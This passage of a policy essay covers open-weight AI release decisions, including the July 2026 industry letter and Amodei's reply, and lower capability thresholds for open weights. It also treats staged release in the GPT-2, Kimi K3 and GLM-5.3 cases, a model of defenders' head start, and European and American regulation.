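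An Epoch study from October 2026 supports Papadatos's point about speed. Developers of the Firefox browser had fixed several security flaws in the public code but not yet sent the update to users. In that interval, GLM-5.3 turned the fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Because the developers had already found and fixed the flaws, a faster update would have closed that gap, but a model that finds flaws faster would not have.

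### The July 2026 letter and Amodei's reply

The argument about defenders became a public dispute among AI companies the same month. American officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, Microsoft published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter asking policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open models. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, although both sell mostly closed models, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) noted. The letter had 77 signatories by 27 July, according to PPC Land, and more than 270 a week later, but Anthropic did not sign.

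The letter accepts that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. It argues against prohibition because attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability. It also argues that closed models can fail or be misused too, sometimes in ways outsiders can't detect, and that having only a few closed models creates single points of failure. With open weights, many more people can look for problems and develop safeguards.

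Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in a post Anthropic published on 27 July. He denied that the company had ever sought a ban, and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would not stop misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them. He agreed with the letter that open weights widen access, strengthen competition for some uses and give customers more control.

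He disagreed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. In biology, for example, he worried that a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case.

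The letter and the reply are partly about different threats. The letter's case for defenders concerns cybersecurity, where a defender who finds a flaw can sometimes fix it within hours. In biology, defenders might get the model on the same day as attackers and still need years to produce and distribute a vaccine. In Commey's terms, attackers and defenders may gain the same capability but turn it into harm or protection at very different speeds. Amodei's example is therefore a strong objection to a general claim that openness favours defenders, but it does not refute the narrower claim about cybersecurity. The Firefox study suggests that the narrower claim needs evidence about updates as well as about finding flaws.

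Both sides also have money at stake. Anthropic earns its revenue from hosted access. Many signatories sell chips, rent out computers or run open-weight models for customers, so they gain when more businesses use such models. Commey points out that hosted access can be profitable whether or not it improves security, and that a company may publish weights to weaken a competitor while other people suffer the harm from misuse. These interests don't make either side's argument wrong, but they do mean that its choice is not good evidence of what is safest for everyone else.

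Amodei wants mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and thinks the tests should determine whether open weights add risk. Tests before release could show what a model can do in biology or hacking and how well its safeguards withstand tampering, but they can't by themselves show how quickly skilled attackers would find a substitute or how long hospitals would take to install a fix.

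His other two proposals would affect the lag. He wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, and to stop companies from training their models on American models' answers on an industrial scale. He believes such copying can bring the best Chinese models to within a few months of the American ones. Hosted providers already detect and shut down some copying campaigns, as OpenAI did in July. If these measures delayed the next strong open-weight release, monitoring of hosted models would protect people for longer. But Hugging Face's investigators depended on a Chinese open-weight model, so a longer lag would also leave defenders in their position with weaker tools.

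## How developers and regulators decide on release

A developer has to decide whether to publish a model's weights without knowing how much misuse its monitoring would have caught, or how soon attackers would have found a substitute. It can allow for this uncertainty by setting a stricter limit on the capabilities an open-weight model may have. It can also widen access in stages and release the weights last, because that step can't be reversed.

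### A lower danger threshold for open weights

Many AI companies have published safety policies that consist of if-then commitments, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* explains. The company promises to add certain safeguards, such as admitting only verified users, if tests show that a model has a particular dangerous ability. If the ability passes a higher threshold, the company may decide not to release the model publicly, as Anthropic did with Mythos because of its hacking ability.

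A company cannot restrict public weights to verified users, so a capability threshold that relies on such safeguards is too high for an open-weight model. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend that developers set a lower threshold for open-weight models than for hosted ones.

The capability threshold for releasing a model's weights is lower than the threshold for hosting it, and the gap depends on how well monitoring works. Suppose a government will tolerate ten serious incidents a year from one model. If the provider's monitoring would stop three-quarters of incidents, the provider can host a model that would cause 40 a year without monitoring. An open-weight model reaches the limit at ten. But if monitoring stops only a tenth of incidents, the hosted model reaches the limit at about 11, so the two thresholds are almost the same. A company that claims its monitoring is excellent is therefore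 also arguing for a much stricter threshold for open weights than for hosted models.

Tse and colleagues ask developers to make a single judgement about where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what it can do and how well society could cope. They do not put a number on the difference that releasing the weights makes. They divide possible misusers into four groups, from ordinary users who leave the weights alone to organisations with as much money, data and expertise as an AI company. A provider can try to keep some of these people away from a hosted model, but all of them can get a model that is released for public download.

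A provider can assess a hosted model as its customers will use it, with filters and monitoring switched on. Tse and colleagues want developers of open-weight models to assess the most capable version that a well-resourced group could produce through further training.

They also argue that the same model can be acceptable in a resilient society and unacceptable in a fragile one. For example, a model that finds software flaws does less damage where companies install fixes quickly, and open weights may help them do so. This is hard to apply to a release, because a developer that publishes weights makes them available in every country, including those with weak cyber defences.

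A stricter threshold also leaves room for error in the tests. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the research institute Mila, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. This limitation matters most when developers release a model's weights, because they cannot undo the release.

### Green, yellow and red zones

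Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones according to the risk that remains after the developer's safeguards.

In the green zone, the developer publishes the weights, documents the model and keeps a channel open for reports of problems. A model qualifies only if the risk is broadly acceptable for modified versions too, including those that somebody has trained for harm, so refusal training alone can't put a dangerous model in this zone.

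The condition has to cover modified versions because most of them aren't tested before people use them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes how the models in use drift further from the one the developer evaluated with each generation of derivatives. Providers that let customers retrain a hosted model can detect a harmful attempt and revoke the result. Testing every derivative of an open-weight model would be very expensive because, as Casper and colleagues note, tests involving tampering take a lot of computing power. The developer's worst-case tests before release therefore have to substitute for testing each derivative.

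Yellow means the risk is tolerable only if the developer and the platforms that distribute the model take extra measures. The developer might give access to vetted researchers and auditors, let approved users download the weights, or host the model while it decides whether to release the weights.

A company can keep a hosted model in the yellow zone for years, since the extra measures stay in place. For open weights, most of those measures end with the first public download. A developer should therefore keep a yellow model restricted until it moves to green. It might move because software makers have fixed the kinds of flaw it exploits, or because better tests show that it is less capable than the developer feared, but a two-week wait alone does not make it less dangerous.

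In the red zone, which begins at the framework's red lines, the developer suspends the release and evaluates the model again.

Tse and colleagues also advise developers to repeat the relevant tests whenever they change the training data, the tools a model can use or the form of release. A company that has tested a model for hosting should therefore test it again before publishing the weights. Tse and colleagues would require the most intensive tests, an outside audit and continuous monitoring only for open-weight models that exceed the best closed ones. Models well below that level would need only simplified evaluation.

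It can be hard to tell which of these groups a model belongs to. In Z.AI's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% at finding and confirming known software flaws, slightly ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 83.8%. On a harder test of turning flaws into working attacks, it scored 54.4% against Mythos 5's 78.0%, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. GLM-5.3 would need the most intensive scrutiny if judged by the first test, but might not if judged by the second. The second is probably the better guide to misuse, because an attacker has to exploit a flaw as well as find it.

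### Promises and practice

Tse and colleagues cite the *Meta Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* as an example of a developer acknowledging that methods for monitoring open weights after release are underdeveloped. This supports a stricter test before release, but outsiders cannot tell from it how Meta would decide on a particular model. Özcan and colleagues found in 2025 that Meta, under an earlier version of its framework, had released its most advanced open weights without publicly assessing them against its own rules. That version did not commit Meta to disclosing such assessments, so outsiders could not check whether it had followed the rules.

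Thinking Machines Lab, the American company that makes the open-weight model Inkling, published *A Safe Path to Open Weights* on 31 July 2026. Tse and colleagues take from it the argument that gradual access lets developers and defenders monitor how people adopt a model at each step. They combine gradual access with their stricter threshold. The threshold limits harm from dangers the developer already knows about, while gradual access may uncover dangers that its tests missed.

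Few developers seem to run tests suited to open-weight models. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed evaluations for the particular risks of these models and reviewed 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met their requirements 1 to 4, and most met none. Some developers may have run suitable tests without reporting them. But setting a threshold at a lower capability doesn't help if the developer never measures what a modified copy can do.

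Özcan and colleagues point out that a company can publish a model after minimal evaluation even if a competitor would consider it too dangerous to release. They want developers to have credible evidence that they can manage the risks before opening a model further. Without a shared standard, however, each company decides for itself what counts as credible.

### Learning from hosted use first

A staged release that begins with hosting lets the developer monitor for misuse before it releases the weights and loses that ability. For some weeks or months, the developer can see which harmful requests get past the safeguards and whether programmers are using the model to repair their software, and it can still cancel the weight release.

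Developers can learn little from the logs about what modified copies could do, because customers use the hosted model with its filters on. Misusers may also avoid the hosted model if they know that the weights will be released in two weeks, since they can wait for a private copy. The offenders who warn each other against cloud-based models would probably do this. Seeing little misuse during the hosted stage is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it appears, especially if the developer has announced when the stage will end.

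The stage also has to last long enough for the provider to notice misuse. Suppose misuse starts on the first day, and the provider has a constant chance of noticing it, with an average wait of 20 days. The chance of noticing within t days is then 1 − e^(−t/20), which is 42% after 11 days, 50% after two weeks and 99% after three months.

The 20 days are an invented figure, but Anthropic spent ten days on GTG-1002 even after its systems had flagged the operation.

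#### GPT-2

OpenAI published the largest GPT-2 weights 264 days after announcing the model, according to Commey. That gave OpenAI time to learn a good deal, but it released the weights of smaller versions in the meantime, and with each release it gave up the ability to detect misuse of that version.

The developer watched public forums, where it could have found amateurs sharing fake news made with a smaller version of the model, for example. It also planned to reconsider the release timing if serious misuse appeared, which gave it at least a rough condition for stopping.

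#### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI opened hosted access to Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. Commey records the dates but not what the company learned in between. In those 11 days, Moonshot could have noticed a surge of harmful requests or a serious failure of its filters, but it would probably have missed a careful group that sent a few requests a day.

Outside testing can reveal a model's dangerous capabilities sooner than waiting for misuse. American and British government institutes tested Kimi K3 that July on 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in hardened software. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Kimi K3 never achieved the most severe outcome, running arbitrary code on the target, while the most capable closed models did so in 20 tasks on average with their safeguards off. If Kimi K3 had matched those models, Moonshot AI would have had a strong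 reason to withhold the weights, provided it received the result before 27 July.

#### GLM-5.3

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. It would use the time to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay. Concordia AI wrote the framework with Z.AI, so neither is a neutral judge of this release.

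The framework presents GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release, in which vetted security partners evaluated the model before other users got access. But customers could use the model through Z.AI's coding products from the day of the announcement, according to My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. Only the security partners had access to a set of sensitive features for exploiting flaws, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

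This arrangement could have taught Z.AI more than either group alone. Skilled partners could find out how far the model would go in an attack, and ordinary customers' requests could show where its safeguards failed. On 17 August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with such skills would probably make cyber threats grow much faster. OpenAI is a competitor that sells hosted access, but his warning came while Z.AI could still have changed its plans.

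Z.AI published the weights after a delay of about two weeks, on the schedule it had promised. It does not appear to have said what test result would have made it cancel the release. It already knew that the model's hacking scores had jumped, more than doubling on the harder test, and had responded only by delaying the release.

In Epoch AI's October test, GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks. A longer hosted stage might have uncovered this ability before release, since the test was cheap enough for Z.AI or its partners to have run it in August. A bad result would have given Z.AI a reason to wait until browser makers could deliver their fixes faster.

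The table sets the three releases side by side. The stopping condition for GPT-2 was OpenAI's own, and the other two are suggestions.

| Model | Steps | What the developer could learn in time | Finding that would justify stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Four sizes of weights over 264 days | Misuse that people discuss in public, results from outside researchers | Serious misuse of a smaller version |
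| Kimi K3 | Hosted access, then weights after 11 days | Large or clumsy misuse, obvious failures of the filters | Outside tests showing hacking ability equal to the best closed models |
| GLM-5.3 | Partners and hosted customers, then weights after about two weeks | The same, plus what skilled security teams could do with the model | Cheap, reliable attacks on common software before users can install fixes |

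### A head start for defenders

A developer can also use the time before release to let selected defenders fix their systems. This helps only if the defenders finish before the weights become public or attackers get a substitute for the model.

Commey's formula gives the chance of that. Let μ be the yearly rate at which defenders put protection in place, so that they need 1/μ years on average. Let λ be the yearly rate at which skilled attackers find a substitute, and τ the length of the window in years. The chance that defenders finish during a very short interval dt at time t is μe^(−μt)dt. The chance that attackers still have no substitute at that time is e^(−λt). Multiplying the two and adding up all the intervals from 0 to τ gives:

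μ/(μ + λ) · (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The fraction μ/(μ + λ) is the chance that defenders win the race if the window never closes. The second part lowers that chance because the window closes at time τ, when the developer publishes the weights.

With a two-week window, like GLM-5.3's, and the rates from Commey's standard example, defenders have about a 9% chance of being protected first. In that example, defenders need about five months on average (μ = 2.5 per year) and attackers just over a year (λ = 0.95 per year). The fraction μ/(μ + λ) is 2.5/3.45, or 0.72, and the second part is 1 − e^(−3.45 × 14/365), or 0.12. Their product is about 0.09.

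At these rates, defenders would beat the attackers about 72% of the time if the window stayed open. Their main problem is that two weeks is too short for them to finish. To have an even chance, they would need to put protection in place in about 20 days on average.

Z.AI's own search for flaws suggests how much work such a window may involve. The company reported 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, according to My Big Plunge. When it announced GLM-5.3, it had publicly disclosed 53 of them and was keeping the rest confidential while it notified the projects. Some projects may have fixed flaws before disclosure, so the 53 don't show how many remained open. But for each flaw, maintainers have to check the report, write a fix and get users to install it, which can easily take longer than two weeks.

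Public institutions can speed this up. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house that receives reports of flaws found with AI, verifies them and passes them to government and critical-infrastructure defenders. Commey notes that the announcement gave no figures for how quickly anyone had fixed the flaws, so Gold Eagle's effect on μ is unknown.

Commey's formula assumes that no partner leaks the model and that every fix works. It also treats defenders as one organisation, though some will finish long before others. Commey therefore recommends that developers tie the length of the window to progress, such as tested patches and coverage of important open-source software. A developer that followed this advice would publish the weights when enough defenders were ready, rather than on a fixed date. It would also have to decide what to do if a rival published a similar model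 first, because the window would then protect very little.

### European duties after release

*The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* (Mougán, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) describes the European Union's AI Act as the first binding attempt to regulate AI according to risk. The Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk", have additional duties.

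A provider that publishes a model's weights still has these extra duties, which Tse and colleagues list as evaluating the model, testing it against attacks, maintaining cybersecurity, and tracking and reporting serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice, completed in July 2025, helps companies comply.

The legal duty to track incidents can cover only those a provider finds out about, so it does not replace detection. If the misuse happens on private copies of the model, the provider can comply fully and still have almost nothing to report.

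According to Özcan and colleagues, the Code acknowledges that developers will struggle to monitor open weights after release, and encourages them to focus on safeguards beforehand, clear documentation and warnings to businesses that build on the model. This is sensible, but it gives developers little incentive to look for misuse, since those that search harder will have more incidents to report. Regulators could strengthen the duty by expecting developers to search public derivatives and to arrange for hosting companies to report any misuse they see.

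Responsibility can also pass to whoever modifies a model. Under the European rules, that person or company becomes the model's provider if the changes significantly alter its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. This makes sense for a firm that turns an open-weight model into a much stronger product, but it will do little about an anonymous uploader, who is unlikely to report incidents to EU regulators. Tse and colleagues consider it unsettled who is responsible when people modify an open-weight model to cause harm.

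Under Article 93 of the Act, the European Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. This could end nearly all use of a hosted model in the Union, because customers need the provider's servers. It could not reach all existing copies of a model whose weights are open, as the January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* makes clear.

Withdrawing an open-weight model could still have some effect. The developer would remove its download page and close any hosted version. Large platforms and hosting companies might drop the model too, and law-abiding businesses would have a reason to replace it. Casual misusers would then find it harder to get. However, a website outside the Union could ignore a request to take the model down.

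The Commission's power is therefore most useful during a hosted stage, when the model can still be withdrawn. If regulators received the results of worst-case tests then, they could object before the developer released the weights. Regulators who act only after a serious incident with the open weights can reduce further spread and influence the next release.

### California, New York and Washington

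California's SB 53 requires the developers of the most advanced models to publish how they manage severe risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days of discovering them. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents.

Both periods start only when the developer learns of an incident. A short deadline makes a hosted provider act quickly on what its investigators find, but it cannot help a developer without logs. The required publications may matter more for open weights. If a developer has to explain its thresholds, outsiders can ask whether it tested a modified copy and what result would have stopped the release.

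*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* observes that governments have mostly required companies to be open about such risks and have seldom told them which technical safeguards to use.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, published the best-known federal study of open weights in 2024, under an executive order by President Biden. The study recommended against restricting open weights at that time, and recommended that the government collect evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew. It described restriction as one of the strongest safeguards available, but gave no clear way to decide when to use it. President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, and the study is now mainly of historical interest.

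Federal policy has since favoured open weights. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 supports them and seeks wider access to computing power. The government has tried to slow competitors by controlling exports of advanced chips rather than by restricting open weights. Commey points out that such controls may delay the training of future Chinese models but can't stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing one it has already trained. China's own rules impose duties on companies that offer AI services to the Chinese public but give the authorities no power to recall copies abroad.

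The American position may be changing. When Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, Axios reported that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models as they caught up with closed ones. A rule on American developers would leave Chinese weights available, but it could still reduce casual misuse if it led platforms and hosting companies to drop dangerous models.

The US government also has reasons to want models that nobody else can switch off. A national-security memorandum of June 2026 lets agencies adapt open-source systems when ordinary commercial access doesn't suit their work. It also tells them to prevent suppliers and adversaries from disabling or substantially changing the systems they depend on. A military planner who runs open weights on a government machine has that protection because the developer doesn't control the copy, which is also why an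 order to withdraw a released model is so weak.
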